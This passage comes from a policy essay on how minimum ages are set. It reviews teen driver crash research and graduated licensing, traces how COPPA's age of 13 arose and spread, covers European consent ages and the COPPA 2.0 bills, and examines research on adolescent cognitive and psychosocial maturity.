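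Age also affects crash risk. *Effects of age and experience on young driver crashes* (McCartt, Mayhew and colleagues, 2009) reviewed eleven studies that tried to separate age from time since licensing. Teenagers crashed far more than drivers over 25 who had held a licence equally long, even after researchers allowed for mileage. Beginners aged 16 crashed more than beginners aged 17, but beginners aged 17 did not consistently crash more than those aged 18 or 19. Most of the studies that compared the effects of age and experience found that experience mattered more.

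Only two of the eleven studies were American, and both measured experience in whole years, which is too coarse when the biggest improvement takes six months. *Young Driver Crash Rates in New Jersey by Driving Experience* (Curry, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2014) used much finer data. It linked licensing and police crash records for all 410,230 people who got a New Jersey licence between the ages of 17 and 20 from 2006 to 2009, and counted each group's crashes for 24 months. New Jersey suits the question because it applies the same staged rules to every new driver under 21, so 17- and 19-year-old beginners start on the same terms.

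The table gives crashes per 10,000 drivers in a single month.

| Month since licensing | Started in the month after turning 17 | Started at 18 | Started at 19 | Started at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 204 | 183 | 169 |
| 6 | 170 | 165 | 170 | 161 |
| 12 | 139 | 137 | 138 | 109 |
| 24 | 86 | 115 | 116 | 102 |

In the first month, drivers who start at 17 crash 25% more often than those who start at 18 and 50% more often than those who start at 20. By the sixth month, the difference has almost gone. Being 17 seems to add danger mainly in the first weeks of driving.

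Comparing people of the same age isolates experience more directly. Among drivers who had just turned 18, those with a year of driving experience had 141 crashes per 10,000 drivers in the month, about a third fewer than the 212 among those in their first month of driving.

Neither comparison is an experiment, because drivers choose when to start. About half of New Jersey's young drivers get their licence within a month of turning 17, and those who wait tend to be poorer and to have a higher crash risk to begin with. The records also don't include mileage. The low crash rate among early starters at 24 months may therefore be partly due to family income and newer cars.

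### What a year's wait saves

*Teenage Driving, Mortality, and Risky Behaviors* (Huh and Reif, 2021) applies the birthday comparison to the minimum driving age in US states. Deaths from all causes rose by 5.8 per 100,000 at that birthday, or 15%, and deaths in vehicles accounted for 4.9 of the rise. The jump at the drinking age was 7.7. Barring younger teenagers from driving saves lives while the bar lasts, but as with drinking, the jump alone cannot show whether it prevents those deaths or only delays them.

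Comparisons between states give some idea of how licensing age affects crashes. New Jersey licenses drivers at 17, while Connecticut allowed licences at 16. According to IIHS figures reported by the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2008), New Jersey had 4.4 drivers aged 16 in fatal crashes per 100,000 people of that age, against 20.7 in Connecticut. At 17, the rates were 32.3 in New Jersey and 31.1 in Connecticut, according to Automotive Fleet, another trade publication. The later start was associated with about 16 fewer drivers in fatal crashes per 100,000 people at 16, and about one more at 17.

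Williams, Karpf and Zador (1983) had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier in *Variations in minimum licensing age and fatal motor vehicle crashes*. They estimated that raising the licensing age from 16 to 17 would cut fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers by 65% to 85% without increasing the rate at older ages.

The near tie at 17 doesn't show that practice is worth little, even though Connecticut's 17-year-olds could have had a year more of it than New Jersey's. These are rates per head of population, so they reflect both skill and the amount of driving. New Jersey probably had fewer 17-year-olds on the road, because some had not started driving yet, and that would hide a higher risk among those who had.

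The case for waiting another year, from 17 to 18, is weaker. Curry and colleagues' monthly rates add up to roughly 2,146 first-year crashes for every 10,000 people who started driving just after turning 17. If these people had waited until 18 and then crashed as often as those who did start at 18, they would have avoided those crashes. But they would have had 756 extra crashes at 18, because they would have been beginners, and about 440 extra at 19, assuming the early starters' rate stayed at its month-24 level. These later crashes would have offset more than half of the benefit.

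That share is probably too high, because some people who start driving at 18 crash more for reasons unrelated to starting late. But it gives an estimate of how large any displacement is, which the drinking studies could not do with any confidence. Together with McCartt and colleagues' review, it also supports choosing 17 over 16 more strongly than choosing 18 over 17. Few minimum ages have evidence that compares neighbouring years.

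### Friends in the car and driving after dark

Passengers seem to affect beginning drivers differently depending on the driver's age, which we wouldn't expect if inexperience were the whole problem. *Carrying passengers as a risk factor for crashes* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2000) combined US records of fatal crashes from 1992 to 1997 with a national travel survey to calculate driver deaths per trip. Compared with a 16-year-old driving alone, a 16-year-old was 1.39 times as likely to die on a trip with one passenger, 1.86 times with two, and 2.82 times with three or more. For 17-year-olds, the figures were 1.48, 2.58 and 3.07.

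The risk rose with passengers by day and by night, and for male and female drivers. But trips with three friends may differ from trips alone in ways that a travel survey misses, such as speed or purpose. Comparing passengers of different ages is a useful check. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, funded by American motoring clubs, found that a 16- or 17-year-old driver's risk of death quadruples with three or more passengers under 21 and falls by 62% with a passenger of 35 or older. Parents probably supervise the driver, while friends may encourage risks, which fits what psychologists report about peer influence in adolescence.

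Other data that the National Academies reproduce show that passengers raise crash risk less as drivers get older. A 16-year-old's crash risk roughly doubled with passengers, from 2.28 to 4.72 times that of a driver aged 30 to 59. For drivers aged 25 to 29, it rose only from 1.28 to 1.69. Most drivers in their late twenties have been driving for years, so this pattern again does not separate age from experience. Whatever the cause, driving with passengers is dangerous for 16-year-olds, and a law can prohibit it.

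Teenagers also have more fatal crashes per mile at night than by day, and the gap is wider for them than for adults in their thirties. According to Weast, 35% of teenage driver and passenger deaths on US roads in 2024 happened between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m.

### The three stages

The idea of staged licensing came before most of this evidence. In the early 1970s Patricia Waller, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, proposed that beginners first gain experience under the safest conditions and then take on harder ones step by step, as apprentices do in other dangerous work. New Zealand enacted a full version in 1987. Ontario followed in 1994 with a scheme covering new drivers of every age, and Florida adopted the first American scheme in 1996.

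By then, differences between state laws had given researchers some evidence for the individual restrictions. Ferguson, Leaf and colleagues (1996), in *Differences in young driver crash involvement in states with varying licensure practices*, found that injury crash rates among 16-year-old drivers were highest in Delaware and Connecticut, which gave them unrestricted licences. Rates were lower in Pennsylvania and upstate New York, which had night curfews for 16-year-olds, and much lower there during curfew hours. They were lowest in New Jersey and the Long Island counties of Nassau and Suffolk, which mostly did not let 16-year-olds drive alone.

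Every US state now has some form of three-stage licensing. New Jersey's shows how the parts fit together:

- **Learner's permit**, from 16. The learner drives only under supervision, for at least six months.
- **Intermediate licence**, from 17. The driver may go out alone, but not between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., not with more than one passenger unless a parent is in the car, and not while using a phone. This lasts at least a year.
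- **Full licence**, from 18, for those who have completed both earlier stages.

The learner stage lets beginners practise beside an adult. The intermediate stage lets them drive alone while they improve fastest, but not in the conditions in which teenagers die most often. Chen and colleagues used their results to argue for passenger limits, and many states added them. The scheme still depends on a minimum age for each stage, and its compulsory waiting periods raise the age at which a person can first drive alone.

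State licensing rules vary a great deal. When Curry and colleagues wrote in 2014, a teenager could get an intermediate licence in South Dakota at 14 years and three months. IIHS now recommends a permit at 16, 70 hours of supervised practice, and an intermediate licence at 17 that bars all teenage passengers and any solo driving after 8 p.m.

### How much the stages help

Reviewers largely agree that graduated licensing reduces crashes among the youngest drivers. The 2011 Cochrane review by Russell and colleagues found that crashes fell in every jurisdiction it covered, with a median fall of about 15% in crashes per head among 16-year-olds in the first year. Stricter programmes reduced crashes more. Salam, Arshad and colleagues (2016), in *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, pooled five studies and found a reduction of 19% (range 12% to 25%). They rated that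 evidence low quality, mainly because three of the five studies only compared crashes before and after a change.

Total deaths are less informative. Crashes killed 5,819 American teenagers in 1996 and 2,899 in 2024, a 50% fall that coincides almost exactly with the spread of graduated licensing. But cars became much safer over those years, and *Driving Among High School Students* (Shults, Olsen and Williams, 2015) adds that teenagers may also be getting licences later and driving less.

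An evaluation from Queensland, Australia, illustrates how much these other changes can matter. The state tightened its scheme in July 2007. It doubled the minimum learner period to a year, required 100 hours of supervised practice, and limited newly qualified drivers under 25 to one passenger under 21 late at night. Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, examined monthly crash rates from 1999 onwards with an interrupted time series, a method that tests whether a trend breaks when a rule changes:

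log(yₜ) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Gₜ + β₃(t × Gₜ) + eₜ

Here yₜ is the number of crashes per 10,000 novice licences in month t, and Gₜ is 0 before the change and 1 after. β₁ is the trend before the change, β₂ is any immediate step, and β₃ is the change in slope. The error term eₜ allows for each month resembling the ones before it. Senserrick and colleagues found no clear step, but the slope changed by about 1.1% a month, and novice crashes fell by about 13% a year. A gradual effect is plausible because a longer learner period can help only people who have yet to go through it.

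Crashes fell by 9.3% a year among newly qualified drivers on the restricted licence, but they also fell by 6.7% a year among fully licensed drivers aged 25 to 29, so most of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody fell by 3.6% a year among the newly qualified drivers and 2.4% among the older ones, and novices' share of all such crashes in the state did not change significantly.

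Alcohol-related crashes among novices fell faster than any other type, by 18.6% a year, though the alcohol rule for novices under 25 had not changed. Senserrick and colleagues suggest that the night passenger limit kept young people from driving home after drinking together. But the global recession began soon after the new rules, and young people with less money may have gone out less. The new rules probably reduced crashes overall by a modest amount, but whether they reduced deaths is uncertain.

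### More fatal crashes at 18

The most serious objection came from Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*. They compared states and years with and without graduated licensing from 1986 to 2007. Strong programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes per head among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. They estimated that graduated licensing since 1996 had led to 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18, which offset about four-fifths of the gain. Across all drivers aged 16 to 19, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

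Nobody knows for certain why 18-year-olds did worse. Masten and colleagues suggested that some teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules, which in most states end at that age, and then start driving alone with little or no practice. Teenagers who do go through the stages may also miss practice they need. For example, a driver who is not allowed to carry friends at 17 has to learn to do so at 18, when no limits apply.

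Some evidence suggests that teenagers who delay getting a licence are mostly not trying to avoid graduated licensing. Tefft, Williams and Grabowski (2014), in *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, surveyed 1,039 young Americans and found that only 54% had got a licence before 18. Most of those who waited gave ordinary reasons, such as having no car or the cost of driving. Fewer than one in four called the special rules for young drivers an important reason. If the rules had held this group back, they should have got licences sooner after turning 18 than the others who waited, but they did not. Late licensing was also common before graduated licensing existed. In a 1990 survey, only 41% of 16-year-olds and 70% of 17-year-olds had a licence.

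But the rules can also miss young people who aren't trying to avoid them. In households earning under $20,000, 25% of young people had a licence before 18, compared with 79% in households earning $100,000 or more. A scheme that ends at 18 protects the children of better-off families but leaves out many from poorer families, who start driving later and are already at higher risk.

In Ohio, applicants under 18 must take 24 hours of classes, eight hours of professional lessons and 50 hours of practice, and hold a permit for six months. Applicants aged 18 or over face none of these requirements. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took the driving test in 2018. In their first year with a licence, drivers licensed at 16 had 130 crashes per 1,000 drivers, those licensed at 17 had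 158, and those licensed at 18 had 180. The 18-year-olds had also practised for less time and failed the test more often.

This is the reverse of New Jersey, where the youngest beginners crashed most. Ohio's 18-year-olds are exempt from the rules, and Walshe and colleagues think that the lack of required training and a learner period may be part of the reason. Their figures suggest that it cannot be the whole reason. Ohio's 16- and 17-year-olds face the same requirements, yet the 17-year-olds crashed 22% more often. Beginners aged 21 to 24, who are also exempt, had 131 crashes per 1,000, almost the same rate as 16-year-olds. Differences in who gets a licence at each age must also matter.

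Income explains part of the difference between the age groups. Drivers from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods had 176 crashes per 1,000 in the first year, compared with 98 for those from the richest tenth. After adjusting for neighbourhood income, permit time and test results, the advantage of 16-year-olds over 18-year-olds shrank from 28% to 19%. Walshe and colleagues had no mileage data, so part of the remaining gap could be because 18-year-olds drive to work while 16-year-olds drive to school.

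New Jersey's records suggest a further cause of crashes, the lifting of restrictions. Drivers there get a full licence only by visiting a licensing office, so some keep the restrictions longer than others. Those who moved up in the thirteenth month, as soon as they could, had a crash rate 24% higher that month than those who stayed on the intermediate licence. For those who moved up in the eighteenth month, the gap was 81%. Their crash rates had not been unusually high before the change, so they were not simply worse drivers. But they may have sought a full licence because they were about to drive more, and Curry and colleagues could not tell whether they did.

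Extending the rules past 18 is the natural response. New Jersey applies them to all beginners under 21, and Weast cites research in which its scheme reduced crashes among 18-year-olds. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Older Novice Driver Crashes in New Jersey* found no compelling case for covering people who start between 21 and 24, which suggests the rules can stop at around 21. Extending Ohio's compulsory lessons would be harder to justify, because training, tests and a licence cost $400 to $550 there, and Walshe and colleagues warn that the expense could keep poorer people from driving.

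Weast maintains that graduated licensing does not raise crash rates among older teenagers and says the most recent work confirms this, though the newest study she lists dates from 2016. The dispute matters less for New Jersey's version of the scheme than for the one most states use, which places no restrictions on an 18-year-old beginner.

### What the scheme needs in order to work

Graduated licensing depends on the state knowing who each driver is and when they started, and being able to take their licence away. Queensland also makes learners and newly qualified drivers display coloured plates, so that police can see a driver's stage from outside the car. Staged access to chatbots would need substitutes for both the licence and the plates.

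The test also helps, though less than its prominence suggests. In Ohio, each failed attempt before passing was associated with an 8% higher crash rate in the first year, so the test identifies weaker drivers, but most of them later pass and drive.

*Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of programmes for novice drivers, calls the evidence for graduated licensing substantial but describes police enforcement of the limits as lax. That makes parents important, since they usually control the car and know who is in it late at night. The review notes that parents can set limits but often do not. Monitoring devices help only when parents are involved. Weast describes a randomised trial in which instant warnings to teenagers reduced risky driving only when their parents also received reports.

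Arkansas also lets parents apply for a waiver from these rules so that a child of 14 or 15 can drive alone to places such as school or work. *Is a driver's license age waiver worth a teen's life?* (Porter, Miller and colleagues, 2018) found that the state issued about 30 waivers per 1,000 children of those ages, and that officials must approve any application with the right documents. Most of the 24 drivers aged 14 or 15 who died in Arkansas between 2004 and 2014 crashed at the hours when children travel to and from school. The records do not show how many had waivers.

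Finally, time in the early stages has to make people safer later, and this is the least certain part. Crash rates are low while an adult sits beside the learner and peak as soon as the learner drives alone, so supervised practice only partly prepares people to drive alone. In Ohio, each extra month with a permit was associated with a first-year crash rate just 1% lower. Weast reports that evaluations of American high school driver education found little or no reduction in crashes, and that skid training seems to increase them, perhaps because it makes young men overconfident.

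More practice may make new drivers safer if they get enough of it. Sweden lowered its learner age from 17½ to 16 without lowering the age for driving alone, and new drivers gained far more practice and became substantially safer, according to TRL, a British transport research organisation. A similar change in Norway had less encouraging results, and TRL could not explain the difference. Much of the benefit of graduated licensing may therefore come from keeping beginners off the road at the most dangerous times rather than from teaching them. In New Jersey, people who had started at 18 and moved to a full licence in their fifteenth month crashed almost as often that month as they had in their first.

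## Setting an age without harm data: 13 under COPPA

The minimum age of 13 on many websites and apps comes from COPPA, the children's privacy law that Congress passed in October 1998, when the web was a few years old. Nobody kept records of the harm websites did to children the way states kept records of crashes, and researchers could not compare places with different online age limits. But the letters, surveys, draft bills and testimony from those years are public, so it is possible to reconstruct how the number was chosen.

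### What the law requires

COPPA covers commercial websites and online services that collect personal information from children under 13. Operators must explain what they collect and how they use it, and must get a parent's consent before they collect, use or disclose a child's information. Parents can ask what a company holds about their child and refuse further collection. The law therefore requires parental consent for collecting data from children under 13, but sets no minimum age for using a site. A nine-year-old may use any site that a parent approves, and needs no approval for a site that collects no personal information.

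Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada, who sponsored the bill, explained its limits in the Congressional Record (1998). An online bookshop for the general public does not become a children's site just because children visit it. It has duties towards a young visitor only if the operator knows that the visitor is a child. "Andy from Las Vegas" is not personal information, because nobody could use it to find Andy. Parental consent has no fixed form, but the operator must make a "reasonable effort", given the technology available, to ensure that a parent agrees.

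### What Congress knew in 1998

The law grew out of a complaint about KidsCom, a website that described itself as a playground for children aged 4 to 15. New visitors had to fill in a survey that asked for their name, birthday, e-mail address, home address and family size. They could earn "KidsKash" by answering questions about products they liked. A pen-pal service gave their first names, ages and e-mail addresses to other registered users. In 1996 an advocacy group, the Center for Media Education, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to act.

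Staff at the FTC (1997) replied that it would probably be unfair to collect such details from children and pass them on without telling parents. A practice is unfair under US law if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The staff relied on the likelihood of injury, because an adult posing as a child could have used the pen-pal service to contact a child directly. They cited no case of this happening, and they did not find that KidsCom had released children's details to anyone outside the pen-pal service. They closed the matter without enforcement action, partly because the site had changed its practices.

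The FTC then measured how common such practices were. In March 1998, 40 members of its staff spent two weeks visiting more than 1,400 commercial sites, 212 of them for children, according to the FTC's press release. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998), in *Privacy Online*, the agency's report to Congress, give the results for the children's sites:

| Practice | Share of the 212 sites |
|---|---|
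| Collected personal information from children | 89% |
| Made any statement about how they used information | 54% |
| Told children to ask a parent first | 23% |
| Said they would notify parents | 7% |
| Required a parent's consent before collecting | 1% (3 sites) |

The 54% is a generous count because the staff included any statement at all, even one in which a site reserved the right to do whatever it wanted with the information. One site asked children whether they had received stocks or savings bonds as gifts and whether their parents owned mutual funds. The agency had also announced which children's web directory it would sample from, so the sites had some warning. Sites outside the directory were probably no better.

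This is good evidence of what companies did, but it is much less useful for choosing an age. The FTC treated sites aimed at children of 15 or younger as one group, so the results cannot show whether companies collected more personal information from 12-year-olds than from 14-year-olds, or whether younger children disclosed more.

The survey did not measure harm either. The FTC's evidence of harm came from an FBI investigation, which had found that predators increasingly used online services to find and contact children, and from workshop testimony that children had encountered attempted password theft and advances from adults in chat rooms. *Protection of Children's Privacy on the World Wide Web*, which FTC Chairman Robert Pitofsky presented to a Senate subcommittee in September 1998, says there was "little evidence directly linking commercial data collection to these problems". It still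 describes such collection as troubling because the practice taught children to reveal personal details to strangers and bypassed their parents.

Evidence about companies' practices and parents' wishes is a reasonable basis for a privacy law if the aim is to give parents control. A family loses control of its information when a company takes it, whether or not a crime follows. In a 1997 survey, 97% of parents whose children used the internet said that websites should not sell or rent children's information. But this evidence does not favour 13 over 12 or 16, since the parents of a 15-year-old may well feel the same.

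### How the line came to be 13

Participants at a June 1996 FTC workshop on online privacy disagreed about the age well before there was a bill, according to the FTC staff's account. Child advocates wanted parental consent for everyone under 16. Others answered that teenagers have a right to control their own information, and that parents can hardly supervise it once a child is past 13. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, preferred to let parents decide, with the help of filtering software, when their own child was ready.

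All three positions concern who should have control, and none depends on measured harm. A child psychiatrist told the workshop that children lack the developmental capacity and moral judgement to decide about releasing personal information, but the staff's account doesn't specify an age. The privacy scholar Alan Westin, another participant, pointed out that psychologists and sociologists had already written a great deal about children, parents and privacy. Two years later, the FTC's report still cited workshop testimony for its statement about children's capacity.

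The reason that the FTC gave Congress for its age was custom. Landesberg and colleagues wrote that Congress and industry bodies "traditionally have distinguished" between children aged 12 and under, whom marketers could more easily exploit, and older ones. They recommended the following:

- **For children aged 12 and under**, a site would need a parent's consent before collecting details that let someone contact the child offline, or that the site would publish or pass on. If a site needed only an e-mail address, for example to notify a contest winner, it could collect the address, tell the parents and let them have it removed.
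- **For children over 12**, a site could collect information without consent, but would have to notify parents and let them have it removed.

The existing custom did not quite match the recommendation. The advertising industry's Children's Advertising Review Unit wrote its guidelines for children under 12, and a 1992 federal law prohibited advertising pay-per-call telephone services to the same age group. In the Wall Street Journal's *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (Jargon), Lee Peeler, an FTC official who helped draft COPPA, also described the rule of thumb as "under 12". These precedents protect children until they turn 12, while "12 and under" protects them until they turn 13. The passage that recommends the age does not explain the extra year, which may have arisen simply because "under 12" and "12 and under" sound alike.

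Peeler told Jargon that research supported the advertising convention because it showed that children aged 8 to 12 could tell advertising from other content. On its own, that finding would suggest an age limit nearer 8 than 13. Recognising an advertisement is also a different ability from judging what a company might do with a home address.

In July 1998 Bryan and John McCain introduced the bill that became COPPA. The U.S. Senate's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998* (1998) kept the FTC's two levels. It required websites to get a parent's consent to collect data from children under 13, and to give parents of older children notice and a chance to stop the collection. An FTC commissioner told a congressional subcommittee that the bill was "fully compatible with our recommendation". Through careless drafting, one clause extended the lighter duty to everyone under 17 while the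 bill defined a child as someone under 16, so 16-year-olds would apparently have had no protection.

Jargon reports that the initial bill from Edward Markey, then a congressman from Massachusetts, defined a child as anyone under 16. E-commerce companies objected because they did not want to lose a lucrative market. Civil liberties groups objected because teenagers who needed a parent's permission might not be able to find information about birth control or abortion, or get help with an abusive home. Kathryn Montgomery, who ran the Center for Media Education, told Jargon she agreed that these were concerns.

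By 7 October, Bryan's revised bill defined a child as anyone under 13 and no longer included the lighter duty towards teenagers. Bryan told the Senate that the sponsors had worked out the changes with the marketing and online industries, the FTC, privacy groups and First Amendment organisations. The session was nearly over, so the committee had no time to file a report, which would normally explain its choices. Two weeks later the bill became law as part of a large spending act.

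The table sets out the main proposals.

| Proposal | Parental consent | Notice to parents and a right to object |
|---|---|---|
| Child advocates, 1996 | Under 16 | |
| FTC report, June 1998 | 12 and under, for most uses | Over 12 |
| Senate bill as introduced, July 1998 | Under 13 | 13 to 15 |
| COPPA as enacted, October 1998 | Under 13 | None |

In the Senate, the consent age was 13 from the start, and the bargaining removed a separate protection for teenagers. The usual account, that 16 was bargained down to 13, fits Markey's bill but not the Senate's. The difference matters when COPPA is cited as a precedent, because its drafters did not conclude that 13-year-olds could look after themselves. The FTC and the first Senate bill both proposed protections for them, which Congress dropped.

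Markey later said of 13, "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," though there was no more harm data for 16 than for 13. The best argument in the debate was probably the civil liberties groups' point about what teenagers would lose. It at least explains why the right age for consent might fall somewhere in adolescence, since a 14-year-old is more likely than a 10-year-old to need confidential advice. Nobody tried to estimate how many teenagers would go without that advice under each proposed age.

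The Mercatus Center's *Protecting Children Online* describes a dispute over whether Congress meant COPPA to limit online advertising to children or was mainly worried about their safety. Borrowing an age from advertising rules made some sense if the aim was to limit advertising, but much less if it was to protect children from predators, since a 14-year-old who posts an address in a chat room is not obviously safer than a 12-year-old who does the same.

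### How a consent age became a minimum age

Getting a parent's consent is a burden for both parents and companies. In 1998 the FTC suggested a signed form sent by post or fax, or a credit card number. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a think tank, writes that parents may now have to pay a card fee, submit an official identity document or scan their face, often while cooking dinner or driving, with an impatient child waiting to play. Many do not know what the request is or why they are getting it. Companies that ask for consent must pay for the process and will lose some customers during it.

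Companies also have an easier option, because a general-audience service has duties only towards users it knows are under 13. If its terms require users to be 13 and a child enters a false birth date, the company can usually say it did not know. Jargon reports that most websites, apps and social media platforms chose this option when penalties could exceed $42,000 per violation. The age for parental consent thus became the minimum age on most of the internet, though no legislature had voted for a minimum age.

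In its review of COPPA's first five years, the FTC concluded that the law had protected young children without unduly burdening websites, and recommended no changes. But it also noted that children could still lie about their age on general-audience sites, because technology for checking ages was not widely available. It described social networking sites as an emerging issue, and within a few years children encountered the age limit of 13 mainly on those sites.

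Harvard researchers who interviewed American families over five years found that parents and children took the minimum age of 13 for a safety warning, much like a film rating. Only the best-educated and most technically knowledgeable families knew that it had anything to do with privacy. A parent who thinks that experts chose 13 may be stricter than necessary with a mature 12-year-old, and may stop paying attention once the child turns 13. Jargon notes that a 13-year-old needs a parent's signature for a school trip but not for an Instagram account.

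Many parents ignored the minimum age. For *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011), boyd, Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents in July 2011, all with a child aged 10 to 14 at home. Facebook's minimum age was 13, but 55% of the parents of 12-year-olds said that their child had an account. Among all the parents, 36% said that their child had joined before turning 13, and 68% of those had helped to create the account. About a quarter of all the parents surveyed had therefore helped a child get round the rule.

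Only 53% of the parents knew or believed that Facebook had a minimum age, and about a third of those thought it was only a recommendation. When asked about online services in general, 78% could think of circumstances in which it would be acceptable for their child to join below the minimum age. The true figures may be higher, because this was an online survey of parents, some of whom probably did not know about their child's account or did not want to admit it. The survey covers one site in one year and cannot show what the same families would have done without COPPA. It does show that children deceiving their parents was not the main reason the rule failed. Parents wanted their children on Facebook, often to keep in touch with relatives, and the site offered no way to sign them up without lying about their age.

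Once a child claims to be 13, a general-audience site can legally collect and share the child's data, so children who lie lose the protection the law was meant to give them. The false birth date also stays on the account, so a girl who says at 10 that she is 13 will be 18 in the company's records when she is 15. Facebook gave accounts it took to belong to minors stricter default settings and did not show them advertisements for gambling and cigarettes, and she would lose these protections three years early.

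The false ages also make it hard to measure the effect of setting the limit at 13. The birthday comparison that worked well for alcohol needs a jump in access at the age limit, but parents of 13- and 14-year-olds in the Facebook survey reported that their children had joined at 12, on average. Comparing states does not work either, because COPPA set one age for the whole country on the same day in April 2000. So nobody can say with any confidence whether a limit of 12 or 14 would have worked better.

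### Europe's choice of 16, or less

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, also sets a parental-consent age. The European Commission's 2012 draft used 13, as COPPA did. The final text sets the age at 16 but allows each member state to choose a lower one, down to 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15, Italy 14 and Belgium 13.

European countries thus chose four different ages for the same services, which suggests that the evidence did not strongly favor any of them. The rule is too narrow for a difference-in-differences comparison of these countries to give clear results. It applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using data, and the regulation allows other grounds, such as needing the data to perform a contract. Companies could also ignore the national differences. WhatsApp raised its minimum age to 16 across the European Union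 in 2018, even in countries that had chosen 13, and went back to 13 in 2024.

### Revising the number

Congress set COPPA's age threshold at 13 in the statute, so the FTC can change how the law works but not the age. The agency's amended rule, published in April 2025, requires separate parental consent before a company passes a child's data to third parties for purposes such as targeted advertising. It also limits how long companies may keep the data and adds biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face templates, to the definition of personal information.

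Two bills in Congress, both nicknamed COPPA 2.0, would go further, but they treat the age differently. A Senate committee approved the Senate version by voice vote in June 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *COPPA 2.0 Redline June 2025* (2025), and the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026. The House version is part of a larger package, released in amended form on 22 June 2026, that also contains rules for chatbots. The package is called the KIDS Act and is unrelated to the European proposal of the same name.

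*Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act ("COPPA 2.0")* (Zweifel-Keegan and Hales, 2026) compares the two versions of the bill with current law line by line. Only the House version raises the age threshold to 14.

| | Parent consents | Teenager consents | Standard for knowing a user's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | Under 13 | No rule | Actual knowledge |
| Senate, March 2026 | Under 13 | 13 to 16 | Actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances |
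| House, June 2026 | Under 14 | 14 to 17 | Actual knowledge, or should have known |

Both versions bring back the protection for teenagers that Congress dropped in 1998, but they give teenagers the rights over their data that the first Senate bill gave to their parents. This change addresses the civil liberties groups' old objection. Both would also ban advertising based on a young person's own data, up to age 17 in the Senate version and 18 in the House version.

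The choice between the bills decides whether a 13-year-old needs a parent's consent. The change in the last column could matter more. A company that has to act on what it should have known cannot rely as easily on the birth date a user types in, particularly if that user follows primary-school maths channels and posts about a tenth birthday party. But the stricter standard gives companies a new reason to turn away anyone who seems young, as they did after 1998, and may push them towards age checks for everybody.

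Legislators who set an age now may also need evidence that COPPA's sponsors did not. In 2023 a federal court blocked a California law on the design of online services for children. According to the court's reasons, quoted in the footnotes of an FTC commissioner's statement that year, California had not shown that selling personal information harms minors, or that designs leading children to give up privacy protections cause real harm. The FTC could not have shown much of this in 1998 either. A state that chose an age today based on custom and a survey of company practices would take a considerable legal risk.

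New bills still use 13 as a cutoff. In August 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology, which thirty years earlier had wanted parents to choose the age, wrote to senators about one such bill. Children under 13 would need accounts that their parents manage, and 13- to 17-year-olds would need a parent's consent to open an account, according to CADE's *Center for Democracy & Technology urges Senators to rethink approach*. The group warned that the parent-managed accounts could require companies to keep records of children's most private conversations.

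## Reading the evidence on adolescent development

COPPA's drafters took the age of 13 from advertising practice, although psychologists had been studying children's judgement for decades. Supporters of age limits now often cite that research. It is mainly relevant to the claim that a product does more harm to people below the age limit than to those above it. It is much harder to use the research to choose the limit, because abilities mature at different ages and people of the same age differ widely.

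### Abortion and the death penalty

In a US Supreme Court brief for *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), a case about notifying parents before a minor's abortion, the American Psychological Association (APA) argued that by 14 or 15 young people reason about moral dilemmas and personal relationships much as adults do. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), a case about whether states could execute people for crimes they committed at 16 or 17, the APA stressed how immature adolescents are. The Court ended the death penalty for crimes committed under 18. Justice Scalia complained in dissent that the APA had previously taken "precisely the opposite position".

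The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and four colleagues replied in 2009 that both conclusions could be right, because the two situations require different abilities. A girl deciding about an abortion usually has days to think and can consult a doctor or another adult, while teenagers who commit violent crimes often act on impulse and with others. Steinberg's team tested 935 Americans aged 10 to 30 and found that reasoning ability reached adult levels at about 16, while psychosocial maturity continued to develop.

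The reply defends the APA's conclusions better than it defends the APA's wording. The 1990 brief made broad claims about understanding other people, which is a different ability from the reasoning a memory test measures. But the distinction between the two has become the most useful idea in this field for anyone setting a minimum age.

### Two curves in eleven countries

In *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including Sweden and Kenya. Each person took about two hours of tests, and the researchers combined the results into two scores.

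| Score | Test | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity (reasoning ability) | Backward digit span | Longest string of digits repeated in reverse |
| | Working memory | Correct answers about items just seen |
| | Verbal fluency | Words produced in one minute |
| Psychosocial maturity | Resistance to peer influence | Answers to a questionnaire |
| | Delay discounting | How much value a reward keeps when it comes later |
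| | Iowa gambling task | How far a player learns to avoid losing decks of cards |
| | Tower of London puzzle | Time taken before the first move |

Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16, while psychosocial maturity rose at a constant rate until 30. People therefore gained more psychosocial maturity between 18 and 30 than between 10 and 18, and the pooled results show no distinct change at 18.

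Icenogle and colleagues nevertheless recommend a legal age of 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or older for decisions where immaturity could distort judgement. The bend in the reasoning curve supports 16. The case for 18 is weaker because 18 is the age of majority in most countries but not a turning point in the data.

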